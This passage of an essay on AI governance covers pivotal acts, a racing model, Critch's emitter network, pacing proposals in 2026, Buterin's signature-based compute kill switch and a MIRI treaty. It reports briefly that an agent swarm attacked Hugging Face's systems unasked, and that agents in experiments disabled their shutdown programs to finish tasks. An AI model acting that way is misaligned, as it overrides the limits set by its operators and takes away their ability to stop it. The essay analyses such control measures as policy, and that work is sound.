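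Critch therefore separates two ideas that people tend to treat as one. The first is that humanity should have emergency means of destroying hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that emit electromagnetic pulses (bursts of energy that disable electronics), for use if an AGI leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely. The second is that AI companies should be the ones planning to build these means. He supports the first idea but opposes the second, partly because of how the intention to build them affects the companies and partly because an AGI that prescribes such an attack might itself be deceptive or misaligned in ways nobody understands.

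Critch accepts that somebody may have to destroy a country's computers against its will, which is also why burning all GPUs is frightening. He and Yudkowsky disagree about who should do it and whether anyone other than an AI company could. Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life" and challenged Critch to get a much easier ban passed first. Critch conceded that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side if he were a neutral observer from outside the universe, but he thought it unproductive to give up on mainstream institutions.

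One reader proposed a compromise in which a group would develop safe AGI, try to persuade the world's governments to carry out the shutdown, and act alone only if research kept spreading. Another pointed out that the group would have to calculate when to stop waiting, and that an aggressive calculation would make acting alone the main plan instead of the backup. Persuasion by a group with an AGI could also range from ordinary lobbying to secretly controlling governments, and somewhere along that range the governments would stop making independent decisions. Dozens of governments could then sign on to a shutdown that was still one group's decision.

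A third suggestion was a contract in which developers would promise to stop their own projects if whoever built the first AGI asked them to, and the winner would promise to treat them well. Force would then be needed only against developers who refused to sign or broke their promise. That would narrow the enforcement considerably, but the signatories would be giving a great deal of power to a winner they couldn't yet identify.

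### A small model of racing

A forum post called *Claim* models Critch's worry about racing as a game. Two equally capable developers each choose whether to accelerate. An accelerated project ends in catastrophe with probability p. Both developers value catastrophe at −1 and the present situation at 0. The first to build a friendly AI gets u₁, and the other gets u₂, which is less than u₁ but better than catastrophe. If both accelerate, each is equally likely to be first.

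Suppose that the winner can immediately take control of all other AI development. The world then flips the coin only once, even if both developers accelerate, and each of them can expect

(1 − p)(u₁ + u₂)/2 − p.

A developer who stays out while the other accelerates can expect (1 − p)u₂ − p. This is always less than the expected payoff from accelerating, because u₂ is smaller than u₁. So a developer who believes the rival will accelerate does better by accelerating too, however large p is.

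Now suppose that the winner can't stop the loser. If both accelerate, the world flips two coins, and both have to come up well. Each developer can expect

(1 − p)²(u₁ + u₂)/2 − [1 − (1 − p)²].

Joining the race now adds to the danger, and it pays only if p is below (u₁ − u₂)/(2 + u₁ + u₂). With invented values of u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, that limit is about 14%. The same values give these payoffs for one developer:

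| What happens | p = 30% | p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 0 | 0 |
| This developer accelerates alone | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 0.05 | −0.40 |
| Both accelerate, and the winner stops the loser | 0.23 | −0.30 |
| Both accelerate, and nobody can stop the loser | −0.14 | −0.72 |

At 60%, the prospect of a pivotal act keeps a race going once it has begun, even though both developers would be better off if neither raced. Each expects −0.30 from racing and −0.40 from dropping out alone, so neither drops out. Without a pivotal act, staying out is better for each developer whatever the other does, so neither starts.

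At 30%, the result is much less favourable to Critch, because at least one developer has a reason to go ahead whether or not the winner can stop the loser. If the winner can, both race and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If not, one developer goes ahead, the other does best to stay out, and the chance is still 30%. The model therefore supports Critch only when the danger is so great that nobody would want to build the AI alone. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is that great, so the model should be a bigger problem for him than for an optimist.

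The model leaves out some important things, including any danger that hurrying adds to a project, although rash behaviour is half of Critch's complaint. In the second version, the developers hold back because they fear a second unsafe project, which is the danger a pivotal act would remove. At 30%, neither version keeps both developers from accelerating, because going alone is worth 0.40. Institutions that wanted mutual restraint would have to remove that gain through penalties, inspections or something else the developers can't ignore.

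### The emitter network

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system" that many institutions might build. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure and gain a network of electromagnetic-pulse emitters to physically shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. Several states and companies would share the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory.

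Critch says the network would need many more details and improvements, but asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make the world safe. He is interested in how it would come about. Many institutions can make the change piece by piece, without transforming the whole world at once. They won't keep alarming everyone with talk of a group that plans to remake the world by itself, and they don't need a laboratory full of people who, in a phrase he takes from Wentworth, think like "villains". He doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

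Yudkowsky asked for the details that Critch had put aside. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten every system until nobody could hack it, even through faults in the chips. He also asked who would run the "world global dictatorship" in charge of the emitters, and how it would monitor every computer. In the same comment, he asked about violence against countries that refuse. The drones he had in mind would kill political leaders who opposed the plan, to spare civilians. He said he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such things are.

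The word "dictatorship" is unfair to Critch, who had specified several states and companies, but the question about monitoring is fair. Whoever installs an emitter that fires at equipment running a rogue AI has to connect it to something that can recognise a rogue AI. Countries that refuse are also a problem whoever installs the emitters. A coalition can leave them out and accept a gap in coverage, or it can force them in.

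An engineer with a career in hardware and software took the example more literally than Critch had intended, which improved the discussion. The engineer asked how the system would distinguish a rogue AI from human hackers, an intelligence agency, or researchers testing security. They also suspected that a non-nuclear pulse would need an explosive warhead, in which case a false alarm would mean firing a missile, perhaps from the United States into China or Russia.

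The engineer then sketched a design in which a cluster of computers inspects internet traffic. If one detects something suspicious, it sends an encrypted alert in a fixed format to a supervising machine that accepts nothing else. Each computer also reports to the supervisor perhaps a hundred times a second, so that an attacker can't silence one unnoticed. A person reviews every alert before anything fires. The engineer thought that with these precautions a hacker might still cause false alerts or hide from the cluster, but any imperfect detector would make the same mistakes without a hacker.

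Another participant described the four remaining choices for the detector. An imprecise detector that fires quickly shuts down everybody's computers, and one that fires slowly lets rogue AIs through. A precise detector that never receives updates has to be right from the start, although its designers can't test it on AIs that don't exist yet. A precise detector with regular updates can be attacked through the people who write them. This last choice looks the most practical, but its controllers could gain more power over time, much like whoever controls the GPU-eating machines and so decides what the world may build, because the people who write the updates decide what counts as rogue.

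Suppose this network could be run either by twenty states or by one laboratory. In both cases it would forbid the same thing, watch the same computers, use the same pulses and have to last equally long. The differences would be who makes the decisions and how fast. If each state controls its own emitters, one government can't widen the definition of "rogue" for the others, and a state that distrusts an update can decline it. A network run by a single laboratory has no comparable protection.

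This approach is slower and less complete. If each of the twenty states has a 95% chance of taking part, and the chances are independent, all twenty take part only 36% of the time. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the race argument, with governments in place of laboratories. A rogue AI needs only one place to run. Letting more states refuse makes the network harder to abuse, but it also makes a gap in coverage more likely.

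One commenter argued that a group with an aligned AGI would ask it whether to act alone or through others, so the group's earlier attitude would hardly matter. Someone replied that a distributed process might finish before anyone had an AGI, for instance by ensuring that nobody built an autonomous one until researchers had solved alignment. The first commenter agreed that this was possible but thought a crash programme on alignment was much more likely to succeed.

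### Whether small steps add up

Critch calls a distributed process safer. Bensinger replies that "safer" can mean either that a choice is less likely to cause a bad outcome or that a bad outcome is less likely to follow it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned testing for the virus. This was safer in the first sense, because a test that nobody uses can't harm anyone, but Bensinger thinks many more people were harmed by the lack of testing. Similarly, a careful laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is itself less likely to destroy the world, but the world may be no less likely to end.

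He fears that extra steps and institutions will slow down the most careful group while it is building and deploying its AGI, so that it finishes too late or cuts corners. He also expects weak points to be harder to see in complicated plans. These worries depend on the premise that a careless group will destroy the world within a few years unless somebody stops it. The delay might do little harm if that premise is false, but if it is true, Critch needs to show that his process would finish in time, and he doesn't try to.

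Bensinger did not mind people discussing processes, but he objected to making pivotal acts unmentionable. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the world will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it beforehand. The commenter who disagreed with him put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%, and Bensinger gave the same range for processes. He suggested that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously while stating the low odds it gives that option.

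Their deeper disagreement was about continuity, or whether the world changes through many small shifts or a few sharp ones. The commenter objected that the guarded definition of "pivotal" rules out useful plans from the start, such as a process with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. Enough shifts like that might change the world's course. The commenter suspected that a general taste for sudden change led MIRI's researchers to expect abrupt progress in AI, abrupt jumps in the abilities of particular systems, and that any rescue would be abrupt too.

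Bensinger denied having any such taste. He said that AGI is an invention, that an invention doesn't work until it does, and that nobody expects a washing machine to be continuous with a chariot. If AGI arrives suddenly and is dangerous, the response has to be quick, so his view of the response follows from his view of the danger. This answers the charge that only temperament connects his beliefs, but it doesn't establish that AGI will arrive suddenly, which was the original question.

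Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, goes further than Critch. He considers the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because the risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal. Aligned AI systems can speed up alignment research and produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. They can also use up what he calls "free energy", the opportunities an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. If aligned systems have already taken the easy profits and fixed the insecure computers, an unaligned AI that arrives later has much less to exploit. Christiano thinks the search for a single act leads to unrealistic stories and to bad ideas about what AI companies should do.

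One reader compared this with life extension, where each new treatment only has to keep people alive until the next one. The reader added that the comparison works only if AI improves gradually enough for each step to be finished before the next is due. If progress is very sharp, somebody has to prevent the dangerous system altogether or be able to withstand it.

Christiano's alternative to a pivotal act needs the least enforcement of any. Fixing computers and doing research require no inspectors, and nobody has to give up chips. But his argument depends on the aligned systems being at least as capable as the dangerous ones when it matters, and it includes no plan for dealing with a careless developer who gets ahead.

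### Will evidence persuade governments?

Critch's process depends on outsiders who see what AI can do and then act. Wentworth objected that the world had already run a similar experiment with gain-of-function research, which gives viruses or bacteria new abilities, such as spreading more easily. That research had produced plenty of frightening results and ideas for regulation, but governments had not banned it. He conceded that AI was the harder case, since everybody understands why a plague is bad while AI's central problems are hard to notice, and gain-of-function research has no giant industry behind it.

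Critch accused Wentworth of judging pivotal acts without counting the harm done by people who intend them. Wentworth answered that Critch had listed the harms of aiming to act alone but had not shown that a joint effort was more likely to prevent extinction. Wentworth thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for other people's reactions. He offered no calculation, and it's hard to see how anyone could, but he was right that Critch hadn't compared the two approaches.

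Some readers thought of a gain-of-function ban as practice for an AI ban. Campaigners would learn either how to succeed or where the obstacles were, with less at stake than in a failed attempt to regulate AI. Another reader doubted the comparison, because dangerous viruses threaten individuals more than states, whereas an AI clearly able to overthrow a government would get governments' attention. This seems to me the best reply to Wentworth, although by the time an AI had convincingly demonstrated that ability, it would be alarmingly late.

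About a year after his objection, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit as a forecaster for it, though not necessarily much. There was still no ban on research into more capable AI, and he didn't expect one, but the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping such research.

### Pacing in 2026

By December 2026, something like Critch's process had begun. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not yet ask for a slowdown itself. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

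Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says two things changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, that democratic countries and their companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments attempt the same with authoritarian states. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting.

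Critch had expected companies to impress outsiders with surprising abilities. Amodei is an insider, and part of what moved him was an accident at a competitor. Some politicians have also reacted strongly, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who calls in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But the same report quotes President Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Critch was right that alarming evidence would persuade some people before AGI arrived, though he may have been too hopeful about who they would be.

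On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation and called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and resident evaluators. A government agency could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The most unusual principle is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the agency could lengthen, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve later models. Amodei wants this period to prevent AI systems from designing their successors without any human involvement.

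Anthropic has adopted milder versions on its own. It moved the start of its next model's pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) ("Anthropic postpones pre-training of its next AI model by at least six weeks; CEO proposes five principles of regulation"). It may postpone the start again if its safeguards aren't ready. It is also testing a 14-day waiting period, during which its researchers may still use a new model for safety and security work.

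These steps buy very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

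The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. They are also medians of very wide ranges. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week postponement causes a delay of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group suspects that its model slightly underestimates the delay. It wants many years of delay, and would pause AI research now and try to negotiate an international agreement. Even so, it supports the waiting period and would like a longer one.

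Companies that slow down together need a way to check on each other. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested using perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text, so a lower figure means a better model. OpenAI has published the figures for its own base models, the versions before further training. A single number is convenient, but a company could hold its base models steady and improve them with other kinds of training afterwards, so evaluators would also need to check the models.

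The evaluators have started work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting the evaluators in but says the evaluators are not getting an employee's full access, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. In *AI #197*, he describes OpenAI's arrangement as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". He also doubts that compulsory audits would have much effect on a company that wanted to cheat. Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law, SB 53, alongside the one it treats as its real policy.

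The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, advocates similar steps for the whole industry, according to Amodei. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. As of December 2026 many institutions are taking part, but the accord is voluntary and each company can still leave. Amodei's law would remove that option, and it is much narrower in scope than Critch's emitters.

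| Question | Critch's emitter network | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Running a rogue AI agent | Using a much stronger new model to improve later ones too soon, and training or releasing a model that the government has blocked |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Everyone whose computers are in reach | Companies at or near the frontier of AI |
| By what means? | Automatic monitoring and pulses that destroy equipment | Risk reports, tests, resident evaluators and legal orders |
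| For how long? | Indefinitely | 60 to 90 days per model, or longer if the agency chooses |
| Who decides? | The states that run the network, and whoever defines "rogue" | A government agency, by a set procedure |

If the law applies only to companies near the frontier, the list of regulated companies stays short, but a developer two years behind will eventually build what the leaders have now, with no agency overseeing it. If the law applies to every model above a fixed level of ability, it will cover more developers each year as algorithms improve. Amodei's principles combine elements of both, since they address leading companies and also let the authorities stop a model that reaches a certain level without adequate safeguards. An agency that takes the second part seriously will have to oversee more companies over time. Legislators could say so in the statute, which would make the growth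 planned enforcement rather than scope creep.

American statutes don't bind foreign laboratories. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would begin talks by November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* that the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share ways to test advanced models, keep human judgment in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. None of these aims would slow a laboratory in either country.

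Critch thought that a distributed process would cause less alarm than a plan to act alone, and it surely alarms people less than melting their chips would. But China still called the pacing proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, though nobody had proposed interfering with Chinese computers. A government that expects to fall behind under a shared limit has reason to distrust it, even when its proponents are sincere.

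The United States could slow down without China for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American developers closely by copying their methods or training on their models' output. If the Americans slow down, the Chinese have less to follow, so the lead shrinks more slowly than people expect. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States might not need an agreement to regulate its own companies. That seems plausible for a 90-day waiting period, but a lead of about a year can't cover the many years that Lifland's group wants. A slowdown that long would need an answer to Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse.

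## Distributed defence and a switch that halts every chip at once

A country that refuses to join a slowdown endangers everyone else only if its AI can do serious damage abroad. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make that damage harder to do. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called his approach "d/acc". The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. Engineers would speed up technologies that protect people, favouring those that work without a central authority.

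He sorts these technologies into four areas. In physical infrastructure, he wants communities that can manage without long supply chains, because he expects a nuclear war to kill more people by breaking supply chains than by blast and radiation. In biology, he wants air filters, cheap tests and open-source vaccines. Cyber security covers hardened operating systems and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets someone prove, for example, that she is a citizen without revealing which one. Information defence deals with disputes in which people can't easily agree who the attacker is. He is a great fan of Community Notes, a fact-checking system on Twitter that shows notes that users across the political spectrum approve.

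Good defence is supposed to make much policing unnecessary. If computers are hard to break into, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to find each hacker, and if vaccines arrive quickly, nobody needs to go after people for spreading a disease. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, a follow-up essay, imagines an epidemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the virus, and about 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Because filters already clean the air, this is enough to stop the disease.

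The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose that each patient would otherwise infect three others, that filters halve this, and that the 60% of people who follow the advice spread the virus 60% less. Each patient then infects 3 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.96 others, so the outbreak shrinks without anyone forcing the other 40% to comply. A ban on dangerous AI can't tolerate that much non-compliance, because one developer in a hundred could be enough to defeat it.

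Buterin's experience has also made him distrust decentralised punishment. He advised Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which many small donations decide how a larger fund divides its money, and proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a leader are much better at rewarding than at penalising, which is one reason even democratic organisations often leave penalties to a central board. If he is right, a distributed system that had to police people might soon become centralised.

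Buterin is wary of pivotal acts because people don't seem to trust anyone with the power to carry one out. In all nine of his small online polls, most respondents preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. His respondents aren't a representative sample of humanity.

### When attack is easier than defence

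An attacker needs to find only one weak point that the defenders missed. Offence has often won for this reason, according to *ai offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post about which side AI will favour. If a company runs 1,000 systems and each has a 0.1% chance of having a hole an attacker can use, the chance of at least one hole is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Cutting the chance for each system to 0.01% still leaves an almost 10% chance of at least one hole.

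This objection is strong for break-ins, where one hole can open a whole network. It is weaker for epidemics, since a virus that gets past one mask infects at most one person and must get past other masks to spread. But an attacker could release several viruses at once, or design one that the air testers miss, so the epidemic in Buterin's story is an easy test of distributed defence.

Information may be the hardest area to defend. One reader of Buterin's first essay feared that AI would help manipulators more than their targets. A manipulator can try a message, measure its effect and improve it, but there is no comparable measure for training an AI to protect people's judgement. Another reader pointed out that people had years to study the problems Buterin cited as examples of repairing the damage from technology, such as smog and the hole in the ozone layer. With a superintelligence, they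 might not get a second attempt.

The most hopeful reply assumes that extra compute brings diminishing returns. If ten times as much compute makes an AI only slightly more capable, an escaped system won't be far ahead of the ones its pursuers control, and the pursuers will own most of the computers and weapons. They could then win with weaker but reliable tools. Anyone who expects an AI to redesign itself to be far more efficient will reject this assumption. One commenter cited the diminishing returns of current algorithms as evidence for it, but a better algorithm might not have them.

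Buterin writes that somebody will eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government can find and stop every small group working on individual GPUs, and that people with hand-held tools couldn't compete with it. He doesn't claim that filters and secure computers would hold it off. He doesn't want such a government, and his long-term answer is to join people to the machines, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by running human minds as software. Defence has to protect the world until people and machines are joined, which may take longer than building a superintelligence.

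### A weekly permission to compute

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work.

Buterin's first answer is legal liability. Courts could make the users, deployers or developers of an AI pay for the harm it does. They could also make the owners of any equipment the AI takes over pay, which would give everyone with a vulnerable computer a reason to secure it. Courts act after the harm, so liability needs no permanent inspectors, but courts can't do much after a catastrophe. He adds that liability doesn't cover militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

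If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he gives no calculation. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into every industrial AI processor but not into consumer devices. Each processor would keep running only if its trusted chip received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties.

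Each body produces its digital signatures with a secret key, and every trusted chip stores the matching public keys, which can check signatures but can't produce them. Buterin doesn't specify the routine, but in a data centre with 100,000 processors it might work as follows. Each week the three bodies sign a short message allowing all chips to run until the following Sunday. The operator downloads the message and passes it to the processors. Each trusted chip checks the three signatures and the date, and the work continues. The bodies don't learn what the data centre is computing, and its customers don't notice the check.

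Suppose that on a Tuesday one body decides that AI development has become too dangerous. It can halt the processors by withholding its next signature, without sending a command. All 100,000 keep running until the current permission expires on Sunday, then stop along with those in every other data centre. They restart when all three bodies sign again. If such decisions come at random times, the average wait before a halt is three and a half days, which is too slow to stop an AI that has already escaped but fast enough to interrupt a training run that lasts months.

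This design avoids some problems with ordinary emergency stops. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) gives the usual objection that there is no single plug to pull, because AI systems run in data centres around the world, with backups in case one fails. In Buterin's scheme, each processor stops by itself. In some experiments, AI agents disabled the program meant to shut them down so they could finish a task. To disable Buterin's switch, an agent would have to forge signatures or tamper with hardware, which is much harder. The bodies also don't need a machine that recognises rogue AIs, whereas the operators of Critch's emitter network do.

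An owner might remove the trusted chip, so Buterin suggests random inspection. If 1% of the processors in a data centre have been altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can sample only the buildings they know about and are allowed to enter, and armies are unlikely to let them in.

### How soon it would work and for how long

The switch would take years to install, because today's processors don't have it. If every new industrial processor had one from now on and total capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI found for the latest year, the old processors would make up 1/2.6ᵗ of the total after t years. Their share would fall to 10% after 2.4 years and to 1% after 4.8 years. A halt could not cut compute by the amounts Buterin wants until then, and installation would take longer if construction slowed down.

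A halt would also become less effective over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, and the halt leaves 10% of compute running, that 10% could do after 3.3 years what the whole stock could do on the day of the halt. If it leaves 1%, this would take 6.6 years. A halt of one or two years would end before either point. Buterin calls both the switch and liability stopgaps, since whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

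Buterin has kept to the idea since. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that building a "pause button" for 90 to 99% of compute would be better (Basu, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*). In February 2026, he rejected "undifferentiated acceleration" towards AGI, according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

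By November Buterin was closer to Sanders. Voters in ten US states had just decided 41 local measures on data centres, and he wrote that a slowdown in building giant ones seemed good on balance. As Frances (2026) summarises his reasons in *Crypto Bubble Check*, today's data centres will do in four years, or probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two, and the world needs the extra time to protect itself against cyber attacks and biological risks. He also argued that the slowdown would set science back by much less time than it delays AI, because many other things hold science back.

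The wait is four years if methods improve about as fast as the hardware stock has been growing, 2.6-fold a year, and nearly five if their efficiency only doubles each year. A building moratorium binds only the country that passes it, but legislators can repeal it, and it leaves no control mechanism in anyone's machines.

### Which limits would hold

Buterin designed the signatures to be the same for every device, so the bodies can't authorise one processor without authorising all the others. They couldn't spare a favoured army or shut off only a company they disliked. He expects halts that depend on legal orders to end up exempting the military. A government that used the switch against a critic would also have to turn off its own country's industrial AI, which is a strong deterrent.

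The same bluntness would create pressure for exemptions. During the first halt, hospitals, banks and power companies would lose AI services they rely on and ask to be exempted. Granting exemptions would require signatures for particular devices, which would turn the switch into a licensing system for industrial computers. This is a version of Volokh's slippery slope, and the exemptions would probably seem reasonable at the time.

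If all three signatures are required, capturing one body isn't enough to prevent a halt, but any one body can cause a halt by withholding its signature. It could do this until governments met a demand, even one that had nothing to do with AI. A halt could also happen by accident. If each body has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing its deadline in a given week, the chance of at least one unplanned halt in a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14%. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce this to about 0.02%. It would also stop any single body from using the threat of a halt to make demands, but stopping the chips for any reason would then require two bodies to agree.

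American proposals would give fewer parties control of the switch. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran want to require developers of certain advanced systems to be able to slow, restrict or stop them, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) ("They want a red button for AI, and in America they would write it into law"). In a catastrophic emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security, together with other agencies, could order the intervention. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the switch mainly with the companies, which are competing to build stronger models. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, compare such switches to the emergency systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. People mostly agree on what counts as an emergency in a refinery, but Frazier (2026), in *Who,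 If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, points out that for AI it is still unclear who should pull the switch, what it should shut off and when that would be justified.

Requiring signatures from three international bodies could stop one government from deciding alone, which neither bill does. But Buterin doesn't name the bodies, and governments would appoint their members, fund them, or both. If the same few governments controlled all three, the three signatures would amount to a single decision by those governments.

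Only the permission to compute expires each week, so the expiry doesn't limit how long the control lasts. If the bodies quarrel or a government abolishes one, the processors stay off. Buterin intends a limit of one or two years, but nothing in the design enforces it. A real time limit would make the trusted chips stop requiring signatures on a fixed date, so extending the control would take a new public decision.

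Buterin expects the exemption for consumer devices to last because people would find it annoying to go online once a week for a signature. This seems too optimistic, since most phones and laptops are online every day and their owners wouldn't notice one more check. His five-year estimate also works against the exemption. Once a dangerous project fits on a laptop, a switch that exempts laptops can't stop it, and the authorities will have a good safety argument for including them, so this is the limit in the design most likely to be dropped.

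### What later governments could add

When the emergency ended, the trusted chips would still be inside nearly all the world's industrial AI processors. Buterin's switch is a simple case of what specialists call a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature of a chip that can check or enforce rules about its use. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post on the subject, lists others:

- Location checks let a chip prove roughly where it is, which US legislators want for export controls.
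- Offline licensing stops a chip that lacks a regulator's cryptographic authorisation.
- Network checks monitor the traffic between chips to detect large training clusters.
- Workload attestation lets an owner prove what a chip has computed.

Buterin's scheme resembles offline licensing with a single licence for the whole world. Issuing separate licences would be a small technical step, as saving the tapes was for the city with street cameras in Volokh's example.

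A proposal from October 2026 shows how the step might look. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday explain a plan that they published with more than twenty other researchers. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new AI models and make chips that can only run existing ones. Hospitals and banks could keep using their AI, so the plan avoids the bluntness of Buterin's switch, and it needs no weekly signature because the limit is built into the circuits. But Holliday adds that the chips could be set up to run only approved models. Somebody would then have to keep the list, and a government could remove a model from it because of its answers.

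| Question | Buterin's switch | The same chips with added conditions |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule forbid? | Running industrial AI chips during a halt | Running an unapproved model, or a chip in the wrong place, at any time |
| Whom do the enforcers watch? | Makers and owners of industrial AI chips | Also the people who build and use the models |
| By what means? | Weekly signatures and random inspection | Also location checks, individual licences and records of computations |
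| For how long? | One or two years per halt, though the chips always need signatures | As long as a government wants the conditions |
| Who decides? | Three international bodies, each able to cause a halt | Whoever issues the licences |

Halting AI for a year requires nothing in the right-hand column, so moving from the left column to the right would be scope creep rather than follow-up enforcement.

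Other countries would have to believe that the chips do only what the left-hand column describes. A component that lets outsiders turn off a computer is much like a backdoor, a hidden way in. According to ChainCatcher's summary of another of Buterin's essays, even the possibility of a backdoor makes people judge a device by whether they trust whoever built it. Buterin wants open designs that users can verify themselves. China would have strong reason to insist on this for a chip designed in California.

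Designers could also build trusted chips that nobody can update and that accept only one message, which permits all chips to run. A later government couldn't add conditions through new software, but the chips also couldn't adopt stronger signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz reported that in December 2026 US agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. If someone learned to forge the old signatures, halted data centres could restart, and the only remedy would be new hardware.

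Even a chip that nobody can update protects against later governments only until its owner replaces it. If manufacturers can fit the switch to 90% of the world's capacity in two and a half years, they can fit a more intrusive version just as quickly.

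## A treaty that caps AI training and bans some research

Buterin's switch would control machines but leave researchers free to find better algorithms, which is why he calls it a stopgap. A halt that lasts for decades also has to stop algorithms from improving. MIRI now proposes a treaty that would do both.

The change follows from Yudkowsky's own premises. He thought no laboratory was on course to align an AI well enough for a pivotal act, which left his one exception, a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, works out what such a stop would take. They consider a halt the only acceptable protection against an AI takeover, and expect that it might have to last for decades.

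In this plan governments act instead of the laboratory, and they don't need a powerful AI, so a political step replaces the hardest technical one. In 2022 Yudkowsky dismissed as impossible Critch's idea of a shared emergency power to destroy hardware. Three years later his own institute drafted a treaty that gives states such a power. The drafters admit that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist today.

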